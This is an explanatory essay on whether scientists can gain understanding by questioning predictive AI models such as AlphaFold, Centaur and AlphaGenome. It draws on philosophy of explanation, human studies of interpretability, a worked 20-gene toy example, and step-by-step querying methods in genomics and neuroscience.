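# Learning science by questioning a predictive model: explanations, step-by-step queries and their limits

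## What would it mean to understand something that a model can already predict?

A predictive model is a trained system that takes a description of a situation and returns the expected outcome. For most of the history of science, good predictions came from theories that people could write down, teach and dispute. Some AI models now predict better than any theory people can state. These models contain millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusted until the outputs fitted the data. Philosophers and scientists ask whether a person can gain scientific understanding by questioning such a model, and the answer depends partly on what "understanding" means.

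The best-known case is predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines much of what the protein can do. Sequencing a genome reveals the order of the amino acids for cents, but finding the shape of one protein by experiment routinely takes months. DeepMind's model AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order. It has 93 million parameters and was trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out since the 1970s (Nielsen, 2023, *How is AI impacting science?*). In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

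Conventional weather forecasting solves physical equations for the motion of the air. A trained weather model, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, learns from decades of records to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state. It repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. The World Economic Forum's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of science?* (2018) had predicted that "AI oracles" would soon forecast the weather two weeks ahead without using scientists' equations.

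Centaur, the example for human choice, is a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Binz and colleagues built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. *Centaur* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that the model predicts the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models do in almost every experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur's developers regard it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because they take so close a match in behaviour to indicate some alignment with the mechanisms of human thought. The inference from matching behaviour to similar mechanisms needs its own evidence, and the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence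 link uncertainty.

In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggests that most things in nature have a stable structure, which evolved and survived over time, and that this points to a pattern a network could learn. Even if he is right, the pattern could be far too long for anyone to state.

### Prediction, explanation and understanding

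In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) imagines memorising a formula for the positions of the planets. The formula is more useful than the astronomical archives because it also covers dates when nobody observed the planets. But someone who memorises the formula understands why the planets move as they do no better than someone who memorises the archives. General relativity explains their motion by attributing gravity to the curvature of space and time, and the planets' positions follow as consequences of the theory.

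An explanation of this kind often describes a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they interact to produce its behaviour. Understanding is more than having an explanation, since a person can have a correct one without grasping it.

The philosopher Henk de Regt won the Lakatos Award in 2019 for his theory of scientific understanding. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, restate the theory and apply it to nine fields. On this theory, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to them if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". Chemists do this daily. The exact quantum equations are intractable for all but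 the tiniest molecules, so chemists picture the regions where electrons are likely to be. If they see that repelling charges or bulky parts would keep two molecules from lining up, they can expect no bond to form without calculating anything.

Passing the calculation-free test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and the test suits physics best. Natural history, which remains a main source of understanding in fields such as animal behaviour, involves little exact calculation. Most psychological theories are qualitative and yield unclear predictions, so at best they explain how something could come about. For neuroscience, which has many models and few theories, Kostić and Khalifa proposed replacing "theory" with "representation" in the criterion. That wording also lets us apply the test to a trained model. AlphaFold fails it because nobody can look over 93 million parameters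 and predict, even roughly, how a new chain will fold. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* that AlphaFold will change biochemistry but, as a black box, provides no new understanding directly, though people may yet gain some from it.

De Regt also helped turn the criterion into something like a test. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees. At the lowest level, someone can answer what-questions, such as what the charge of the electron is. At a higher level they can answer why-questions, and the most demanding questions ask what would have happened under different circumstances. On their account, feeling that one has understood is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

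Barman and colleagues are willing to assess a person and a model together as a single agent. By that standard, a biologist using AlphaFold might already score well on many what-if questions about protein shapes. This approach is defensible, but it makes this section's question trivial. Scientific understanding here therefore means a person's grasp of why a system behaves as it does, shown by reasoning correctly about new cases *without* the model.

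*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third. If that is correct, science as an institution can know the shape of a protein even if no scientist understands why it has that shape.

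### Deutsch's oracle

Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for making predictions and that its explanations are decoration. He imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist has left behind an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. If instrumentalism were right, people would have no further use for theories, except as entertainment. Deutsch then considers how people would actually use the oracle.

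Someone first has to know what to ask the oracle. Given the design of a spaceship and the details of a test flight, the oracle predicts how the ship will perform, but it does not produce the design. If it predicts an explosion on takeoff, the engineers have to find a remedy themselves, and they must understand how the ship ought to work before they can even guess at a cause.

The oracle could also help in pure research. A physicist who has a theory, and has thought of an experiment that could refute it, can get the result from the oracle and save the cost of a particle accelerator. The oracle replaces the experiment but not the theory, which had to exist before there was anything to test. Nor can it replace every experiment, because someone must describe each one in a language that the oracle accepts, and many would be too complex to type in. Deutsch adds that people have always had one such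 oracle, the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment they manage to set up but does not explain it.

He grants a partial exception for weather forecasting, where a prediction alone might satisfy almost everyone if it were complete and perfect. But real forecasts are incomplete and imperfect. A sensible person takes more precautions if tomorrow's wind comes from a distant hurricane than if it comes from a nearby area of high pressure, and can learn which it is only from the explanation behind the forecast. The same applies to trained weather models as long as they make errors.

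Engineering practice supports Deutsch on the spaceship. De Regt and colleagues report that when engineers explain why an artefact failed, the main mark of a good explanation is that it contains information useful for redesign, and "it will explode" contains none. Biology has a similar gap between prediction and explanation. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites the biochemist Alan Fersht's remark that working out the pathway by which a protein folds is a different type of challenge from predicting its final structure. The practical demand for real oracles also looks much as Deutsch would expect. The motivation for *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 questions on the outcomes of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, is to find out which experiments are worth running before a laboratory pays for them.

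Deutsch's claim about repair is weaker than it looks because he considers only one answer at a time. Engineers could submit the doomed spaceship's design to the oracle a thousand times, changing one component each time, and note which changes prevent the explosion. The pattern across those answers might well point to a fuel valve, even if no single answer contained the remedy. The engineers would still need to know what to ask, since somebody has to divide the ship into components and choose the changes. But the oracle would have helped them a good deal to form an explanation, and Deutsch's account leaves little room for that.

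### What a trained model has that the oracle lacks

Deutsch's oracle explains nothing because he defined it that way. Nobody can examine its inner workings or ask it why a prediction holds. A trained model covers a limited range of cases and makes mistakes, but anyone who has its parameters can read every number it computes on the way to an output, and some models can produce fluent text about their own predictions. The thought experiment therefore shows that predictions alone do not amount to understanding, but not whether a person can reach understanding by using a model such as AlphaFold or Centaur. That depends on what the person can get from the model besides predictions.

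Scientists differ in how much understanding they seek from a predictive model. Kaiser and colleagues describe some who accept the model as a black box and use it to find facts in large data sets. Others try to make it more transparent, either by constraining its design in advance or by analysing it after training. A third group, still small, would leave the model opaque and have it output mathematical theories, which people can test as they would test a colleague's.

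For a person with questions, it helps to separate three kinds of access.

With *outputs only*, the person submits descriptions and reads predictions. People have learned even from this. In 2019, after the chess program AlphaZero had become known for moves that went against grandmaster wisdom, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, began the year's games with White by advancing the pawn at the right-hand edge of the board early 333% more often than before, and he gained 37 rating points over the year. Nielsen, who tells the story, adds that nobody knows how much of the gain came from AlphaZero, and that watching the program play does not reveal why the pawn move is good. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers used Centaur's outputs as a target, repeatedly refining an interpretable model of a single task until it predicted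 nearly as well as Centaur.

A model that can produce language can give *answers in words* when a person asks why it gave a particular output. Such an answer may be a faithful explanation, which describes the process that produced the output, or it may only sound like one.

Access to *internals* means being able to read the computation between input and output. Interpretability is the study of what these computations represent and do, and the hope of learning new science from them is called microscope AI.

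### Three roles for the machine

Krenn and colleagues, most of them chemists and physicists, also open their paper with an oracle, and remark that it would not satisfy scientists. A discovery can be just as unsatisfying. If a computer found the best battery material in the world, but chemists could not use the principle behind it anywhere else, the discovery would transform industry without adding to understanding. Krenn and colleagues identify three roles that a machine can play, based on the literature and the accounts of dozens of scientists.

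As a *computational microscope* it supplies information that experiments cannot yet reach. Simulations of the virus SARS-CoV-2 showed new functions of the sugar molecules that coat its spike protein, with different behaviour in the protein's open and closed states. People then carried the insight over to other biological systems, with no need for a full simulation each time. (The name is close to "microscope AI", but here the scientist looks through the computation at nature, and in microscope AI at the inside of a trained model.)

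The machine can be a *source of inspiration* when it turns up something surprising and a person finds the idea in it. A computer search for the crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected dense NH₃. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar process from acid–base chemistry. Spontaneous ionisation has since become a general principle for matter under pressure that researchers can apply without simulating anything.

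An *agent of understanding* would do the generalising itself. Krenn and colleagues knew of no example in 2022. They say a machine would qualify if it recognised the qualitative consequences of a theory without exact computation and used them in a new context, or if it transferred its understanding to a human expert. They imagined scientists questioning a language model such as GPT-3, then a leading system, to find out whether it qualified.

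The virus and ammonia successes both rest on simulations, in which people wrote down the physical rules and the computer worked out what follows from them. When the ammonia result surprised chemists, they could trace it through principles they already accepted. Nobody wrote the rules for AlphaFold, so a surprising output might reflect a fact about proteins or a quirk of the training. The two cases show that people can come to understand a computed result, but they are weaker evidence that people can do so with a model whose rules are unknown.

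### A cell with 20 genes

The example used from here on is invented and small enough to follow by hand. Biologists can switch each of 20 genes in a microbe on or off, and they record whether the cell grows. They test several thousand of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations and train a model on the results. The model takes any list of 20 on/off settings and returns "grows" or "does not grow". One list together with its answer is a query, also called an in-silico experiment because it is run on the model instead of on the real cell.

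Suppose the biology is simpler than it tends to be in reality. Gene 4 makes a transporter that lets in the sugar the cell lives on. Genes 9 and 15 each make an enzyme that can break down the sugar on its own. The other 17 genes have no effect on growth. The cell then grows whenever gene 4 is on and at least one of genes 9 and 15 is on, which holds for three-eighths of the combinations, or 393,216.

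A perfect model correctly predicts the result of every combination. The rule "4, and either 9 or 15" compresses the whole list into a line, but by Deutsch's standard it is still only a summary, like the formula for the planets. The account of the transporter and the two enzymes is an explanation. A person who understands it can work out, without the model, that losing gene 9 does no harm while gene 15 is on and that losing both stops growth. They can also work out that genes 9 and 15 should stop mattering on a food that needs no breaking down, which the rule alone does not cover. Nobody can ask the model about this because it has no input for food. This is a similar but more modest limit than the one Deutsch describes, where experiments are too complex to type in.

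A biologist who sees only the model's outputs can change the settings and compare the results. If the model answers in words, the biologist can ask why a certain cell fails to grow and might get "because gene 4 is off". That is true of the cell whether or not the model used gene 4 in its computation. With access to the model's internals, the biologist can look for a number that is high whenever gene 9 or gene 15 is on. Such a number would correspond to the cell having a working enzyme, which the training data had no column for.

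## Why can a complete and correct explanation be useless to a person?

The rule for the 20-gene cell fits on one line because 17 of the genes have no effect on growth. A biologist could ask for that line as a direct explanation, meaning an account of why the model predicts what it does, requested all at once. When the biology is more complicated, a direct explanation can be correct in every detail and still teach the biologist nothing.

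### How long is the full account?

The simplest complete account of the model's behaviour is a table that lists each of the 1,048,576 combinations with "grows" or "does not grow" beside it. A biologist reading one row a second for eight hours a day would take about five weeks to finish. They would then understand the cell no better than someone who had memorised the astronomical archives, as in Deutsch's example, would understand the planets.

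A list of causes would be shorter than the table. Some genes act alone and others interact, so the effect of one depends on whether another is on. For example, losing gene 9 matters only when gene 15 is off. Twenty genes form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Suppose every gene, pair and triple contributed its own amount, positive or negative, and the cell grew whenever the total passed a threshold. The explanation would consist of 1,351 numbers, including the threshold. It would be complete and several hundred times shorter, but nobody can look over 1,351 numbers and see what switching off gene 6 will do.

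The description length of something is the length of its shortest complete description in an agreed language, usually counted in bits (zeros and ones). The growth table takes 1,048,576 bits when written out row by row. The rule "4, and either 9 or 15" produces the same table in a few dozen characters. Most tables have no such rule. There are 2^1,048,576 possible growth tables but fewer than 2^k descriptions shorter than k bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the table. Growth tables in nature are not drawn at random, so a particular cell may well have a short rule, but the counting argument means that nobody can assume it does.

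If the shortest complete account is long, every shorter account leaves something out. The omission may look minor. The rule "The cell grows when gene 4 is on" is right for 917,504 combinations and wrong for 131,072, so a biologist who tested it on random cells would find it correct seven times in eight. But it fails only when genes 9 and 15 are both off, and those are the cases a biologist studying the enzymes would want to use it for.

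Sarkar (2022) similarly argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations have to compress more as models grow, because people can absorb only so much. Anything less than a full listing of a model's parameters and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) loses some of the information behind a prediction. But the size of a network is a poor guide to how briefly its behaviour can be described. A network with a million parameters could learn the 20-gene cell, and its behaviour would still fit on one line. Sarkar also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could perform as well if trained alone. AlphaFold's 93 million parameters therefore set an upper limit on the length of a complete account of its behaviour, but they don't show how much shorter that account could be.

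### What readers can use

Working memory is the short-term store that people use while they reason. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that it holds about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later estimated about four. An item can be a group of smaller parts that a person recognises as one unit, which psychologists call a chunk. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "CIAFBINSA", which has nine letters but only three chunks for a reader who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. The one-line gene rule names three genes, so it stays within either limit. Writing things down helps with longer explanations, but a reader still has to combine the relevant parts in their head to work out a new case.

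Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run simple models by hand and to predict how small changes to the input would affect the output (*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019). Participants became less accurate as the number of operations rose.

The largest set of experiments is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online priced New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied an apartment's features by fixed weights and added up the results. In the first experiment, some participants had a version with two features and others had one with eight. Within each group, some saw the weights and the rest saw only the prediction. The two versions gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the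 apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

The two-feature version adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. Participants who saw this formula were better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict. The reported statistics imply a large gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between participants. People who saw all eight weights had a complete and correct explanation of the model, but they did worst of all, behind those who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared both in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and in the second, with 750.

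They also tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. One invented apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. A sensible buyer would not pay that, and participants could lower the price in their own estimates. Those who saw the model's weights lowered it less than those who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, participants wrote down their own price before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, the gap returned among participants who got no warning, at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. There was no significant gap among those who read a message pointing out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms.

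Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment. The warning's effect fits that account. However, the participants were laypeople, and the experiments covered one type of model and one task. The same weights were useful to the researchers, who had a specific question. They wanted to know where the model would go wrong, and they used the weights to find that it overvalued bathrooms and to design the trap.

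Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity are hardest for readers. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, a subject nobody knows beforehand, and answered questions with the rules in front of them. The table gives the average extra time that readers who answered correctly needed for each addition.

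| What the experimenters varied | Range | Extra seconds for each one added (foods) | Extra seconds for each one added (medicines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Lines in the explanation | 2 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Terms in a line's conclusion | 2 or 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Times each condition recurs | 2 to 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, and the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. But people made more mistakes when asked whether changing one condition would alter the outcome than when they applied the rules to a case as given. Barman and colleagues rank such what-if questions as the most demanding.

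Readers were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a recurring combination of conditions had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Each puzzle concerned a new alien, so readers had to learn a concept that they then used for less than a minute. The usual advice to break hard reasoning into named pieces may still hold for concepts that people use for longer, such as the concept of an enzyme, which a biologist uses for a whole career.

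Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test related questions with other tasks, so they are not direct replications. Their results are mixed. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people checked answers from a language model. When an answer was wrong, they reached the right one more often if the wrong answer's text was of medium length than if it was short or long. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that fewer people noticed a model's severe bias when its designers had added uninformative material to the explanation.

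Other experiments suggest that explanations can help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people forecast demand for bicycles. Their average error was slightly lower with a transparent model (108.8) than with a black box (115.9), although the gap is small compared with the spread between participants. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) had 213 participants rate how demanding a task was on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those given explanations in the form of rules, the average rating fell from 64.1 without the explanations to 59.4 with them, although practice may account for part of the drop. Taken together, the experiments do not support a general warning against explanations. The harm occurs when an explanation contains more material than the reader's task requires, and showing eight weights on a screen was enough to cause it.

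### Short or accurate

An explanation of a complicated model should be easy to follow and faithful to what the model computed, but these aims often conflict. No one can follow a complete trace of a large network's arithmetic, even though it is faithful. A simplified account is easier to follow because it leaves out details, but the reader cannot tell from that account alone whether those details matter.

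One common compromise is to explain a single case. In a cell where genes 4 and 15 are on and gene 9 is off, switching off either gene 4 or gene 15 stops growth, and switching on gene 9 changes nothing. "This cell grows because of genes 4 and 15, and gene 9 makes no difference" is therefore a short and true explanation. But among cells where gene 15 is off, gene 9 determines whether the cell grows. The explanation is accurate because it covers few cases, and a reader who applies it to other cells will make mistakes.

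Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that a similar trade-off affects whole research programmes. She studies models that predict how neurons in the visual and motor areas of the brain respond. Neuroscientists used to write these models by hand, mostly as simple linear equations. A scientist can tell from such an equation, without calculating, that more light in the region that excites a visual neuron will raise its predicted response, so the equation passes de Regt's test of intelligibility. Neural networks now predict the responses far better. Their builders know every connection, but the function a network has learned is implicit in the connection weights, and nobody can say in advance roughly what it will do. Chirimuuta concludes that the most accurate models contribute less to understanding the brain than the most accurate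 ones did 20 years earlier.

She limits the claim to models that represent what neurons compute, and even for these the evidence can be read another way. The simple equations predicted well only in a narrow range of artificial laboratory conditions, and some of their intelligibility may have come from the simplicity of the experiments. If so, scientists did not lose an understanding of natural vision when they turned to networks, because they never had one. Two case studies can show that models in these fields became less intelligible as they became more accurate, but not that this must happen. On the account she takes from de Regt, intelligibility also depends on what scientists know and can do, so better methods of analysis could make the same network more intelligible.

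Chirimuuta adds that scientific understanding often comes from idealisations rather than from literally true descriptions. This is a larger concession than necessary, because a short account can be true if it describes the system at the right level.

### Leaving out the right things

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and a complete account of it would give the position and velocity of each. But halving the air's volume at a steady temperature roughly doubles its pressure, and a person can use this rule without knowing where any particular molecule is. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat, pressure and temperature, consists of statements like this. They are short, good approximations that people can use to reason about new cases. Sarkar makes the same point about the equations for flowing liquids, which ignore the fact that liquids consist of particles.

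The conflict between brevity and accuracy is therefore unavoidable only for someone who wants an answer to every possible question. Suppose a second microbe grows whenever at least 12 of its 20 genes are on. The effect of each gene depends on the other 19, so a list of interactions would be enormous. But a biologist who counts the active genes can predict growth from a table with 21 rows, one for each possible count, instead of about a million rows, one for each combination of genes.

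This works because the genes are interchangeable. If each of the 190 pairs had its own strength, no count would be enough. Similarly, as Sarkar notes, there is no general formula for the future positions of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, so astronomers have to compute the motion step by step. Whether a short, true account exists depends on the system and on the questions people ask about it. Thermodynamics shows that such accounts are possible for systems with an immense number of parts, but that doesn't guarantee that proteins or human choices have one.

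People do benefit from explanations at the right level of detail. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, gave participants two explained examples of a category, such as slow-growing cacti, and then asked them to classify six new cases without help. Some participants read the full chain of rules. Others read versions that merged details with the same effect, dropped details that made no difference, or did both. Merging made people significantly more accurate on the new cases, and dropping details made them faster. This is closer to a test of understanding than the alien puzzles were, because participants had to classify the new cases without an explanation.

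Saribatur and colleagues' method is also limited because it treats a detail as irrelevant only in relation to a chosen set of cases. In one of their examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. All the flowers in the chosen set have spiky leaves, so the shortened explanation omits that condition. It is correct for every flower in the set but wrong about a smooth-leaved flower that meets the other two conditions. The gas law is similarly limited, since it fails at very high pressures. Readers therefore need to know which cases a short explanation covers to use it safely.

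Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research on neural networks, has proposed another way to cope with long explanations. Researchers might eventually turn a network into readable code about as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. No programmer knows all of the kernel's tens of millions of lines, but programmers can still repair it because they can work on the keyboard code without knowing how the kernel allocates memory. So a very long explanation can be useful if it divides into parts that make sense separately. People designed the kernel to divide this way, but training doesn't require a network to do so. The cell with 1,351 interacting strengths would be hard to read even as well-written code, because a question about any one gene would involve most of the program.

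### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be correct in every step without anyone understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation, and most of the results took about three hours of heavy computation each. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The comparison with AlphaFold is only partial, because the manuscripts give reasons for theorems and do not explain the model that wrote them. But they show how someone can know that an argument is sound without grasping why its conclusion holds, although the two usually go together in mathematics.

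The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, so people must check the rest by reading. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that some mathematicians worry the value of so many results from a closed model will be hard to judge, and adds that checking a result may take far longer than producing it. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

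A recent test supports the mathematicians' caution. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The systems confidently offered proofs of all ten, but experts found only two correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The result shows that a proof can read well and still be wrong, though those were earlier models, so their failure rate does not carry over to the October manuscripts.

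Lean removes that danger for the proofs it covers, provided that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the theorem. It does not establish whether a result is new or important, and a proof can pass the check even if no person has followed it. Early press reactions are mostly about correctness, credit and how long checking will take, with little about new ideas anyone has learned from the proofs. OpenAI seems to expect that understanding will take separate work. People edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, to make it readable. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company promises clearer exposition in future releases. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians would try to understand the major results.

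## How can a model be questioned one step at a time?

Someone who cannot use a whole explanation can ask for one small piece at a time. Incremental querying means asking a series of small questions, each based on the earlier answers. Biologists, neuroscientists, meteorologists and psychologists have all questioned predictive models this way. Their methods differ mainly in how they choose the next question and whether they can check the answer against the real system.

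### The procedure on the 20-gene cell

Suppose a biologist has the trained model of the 20-gene cell but does not know the rule. They start with all 20 genes on as the baseline, the case they will compare the others with, and the model predicts growth. They then switch off one gene at a time and record each prediction. The model predicts no growth when gene 4 is off, and switching off any of the other 19 genes makes no difference. After 21 queries, the obvious hypothesis is that the cell needs gene 4 and nothing else.

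The hypothesis is wrong, and the biologist has run out of single genes to switch off, so they have to think of a rival hypothesis. Perhaps some genes back one another up, so that losing any one of them does no harm. The first hypothesis predicts that a cell with only gene 4 on will grow, and the second does not. The model predicts no growth. The biologist then starts from this cell and switches on each of the other 19 genes in turn. The model predicts growth with gene 9 and with gene 15.

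The rule "4, and either 9 or 15" now fits every answer, but some of the other genes might also allow growth when several of them are on together. The biologist switches on everything except genes 9 and 15, and the model predicts no growth, which rules this out. The biologist has now made 42 of more than a million possible queries. They settle the rule only if switching a gene on never stops growth, which is the biologist's own assumption about biology.

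In the last step, the biologist deletes genes 9 and 15 together from the real microbe in the laboratory and sees whether it grows. This experiment is worth doing because the two-enzyme rule and the gene-4-only hypothesis predict different results. Deleting gene 6 would not help to distinguish them, since both predict growth.

The biologist never had to read an answer longer than a few words or compare more than two hypotheses at once. The work would have been the same with a model of 93 million parameters. But the biologist had to supply the baseline, the list of things to change and the rival hypotheses, much as the users of Deutsch's oracle had to know what to ask. A badly chosen baseline can also hide an effect. For example, in a cell without gene 4, every gene except gene 4 looks irrelevant.

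### Changing DNA one letter at a time

More than 98% of the known genetic variation among people lies outside the DNA that codes for proteins. Some of it affects how active nearby genes are, but it is hard to tell which variants matter. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes one million DNA letters as input. The model predicts the results of 5,930 kinds of laboratory measurement along that stretch in human cells, including gene activity in particular tissues. Scoring one variant takes less than a second on a single processor.

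Biologists question a DNA model by in-silico mutagenesis, which means changing the letters of a sequence one at a time and recording how the prediction changes. DNA has four letters, so each position allows three changes. *A foundational large language model for edible plant genomes* applied the method to cassava with its model of plant DNA, AgroNT. The paper took the 1,000 stretches that AgroNT most confidently classed as enhancers (DNA that raises the activity of a gene) and tested all three changes at each of the central 400 positions, making 1,200 queries per stretch. Most changes barely affected the prediction, and the median shift in predicted probability was about 0.1%. The few letters that matter therefore stand out, and they often form a motif, a short pattern that a particular protein recognises.

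Avsec and colleagues tried the method on a mutation from T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer. The mutation replaces one letter with three, about 7,500 letters away from a gene called *TAL1*, and makes the gene overactive. They ran the mutagenesis on both the normal and the mutated sequence. No change within 40 letters of the site affected the predicted activity of *TAL1* in the normal sequence, but changes to several letters at the site did in the mutated one. Those letters form the motif of a protein called MYB. Laboratory researchers had identified this motif as the cause in 2014, so the model recovered a known mechanism.

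The queries also revealed a second motif nearby, similar to those that the ETS family of proteins recognises. Like the MYB motif, it affects the predicted activity only when the mutation is present, and its role is unknown. Avsec and colleagues collected no new laboratory data, so this effect is still a hypothesis, but a biologist could test it by disrupting the motif in real cells and measuring *TAL1* expression.

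How far to trust one such answer depends on how often the predictions are right. Laboratories have made the same letter-by-letter changes to real DNA, for a set of short stretches. AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.65 after the researchers fitted a combination of its outputs to the task. For 17,675 natural variants that affect gene activity, the correlation was 0.50 with the direction of the effect included but only 0.10 for its size alone. The model is much better at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity than at predicting by how much. This is a problem for mutagenesis, which picks out letters by the size of their effect, but the weakness may not fully carry over, because mutagenesis compares letters within one stretch while the natural variants lie near many different genes.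 The model is also less accurate for DNA more than 100,000 letters from the gene, and it gives no estimate of its own certainty.

Other researchers have begun to test AlphaGenome's predictions in the laboratory. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* combines laboratory work with queries about *RHD*, the gene that makes blood Rh-positive. Each query compares the gene's predicted activity with and without a variant.

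### Searching for the image that excites a neuron most

Changing one pixel of a photograph reveals little about a neuron in the visual system, because such neurons respond to patterns across many pixels. Neuroscientists therefore use an algorithm to choose the changes. Walker and colleagues introduced this method, called "inception loops", in 2019, and later experiments in mice follow it closely.

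The experimenters first record how neurons respond to thousands of photographs. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* showed 5,100 images to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes Walker and colleagues' protocol, in which an animal sees 5,000 images once and another 100 ten times, each for a quarter of a second. The repeats show how much of a neuron's response is consistent and how much is noise. The experimenters then train a neural network to predict each neuron's response to any image.

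In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* (2019), which used recordings from anaesthetised monkeys, the search then starts from an image of random noise. For each pixel, the algorithm calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would bring the neuron's predicted firing rate closer to a chosen target. It adjusts all the pixels a little and repeats. If the aim is the highest possible response, the search ends with an image that no small change can improve, which may be the neuron's most exciting image. The calculation uses the network's parameters, so this method needs access to more than the network's outputs.

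Finally, the experimenters show the image to the same animal and record the same neurons. Textbooks describe neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond best to edges or stripes at a particular angle. Walker and colleagues found that the most exciting images for mouse neurons contained more complicated shapes, and the living neurons responded more strongly to those images than to the controls. This is much better evidence than AlphaGenome's recovery of the MYB motif, because the prediction was about images no animal had seen and the experimenters tested it on the neurons they had modelled.

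A most exciting image is only one of an enormous number of possible images. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Someone who had seen only the most exciting image would not have guessed the other two. The mouse experimenters therefore also looked for invariances, ways an image can vary without weakening a neuron's response.

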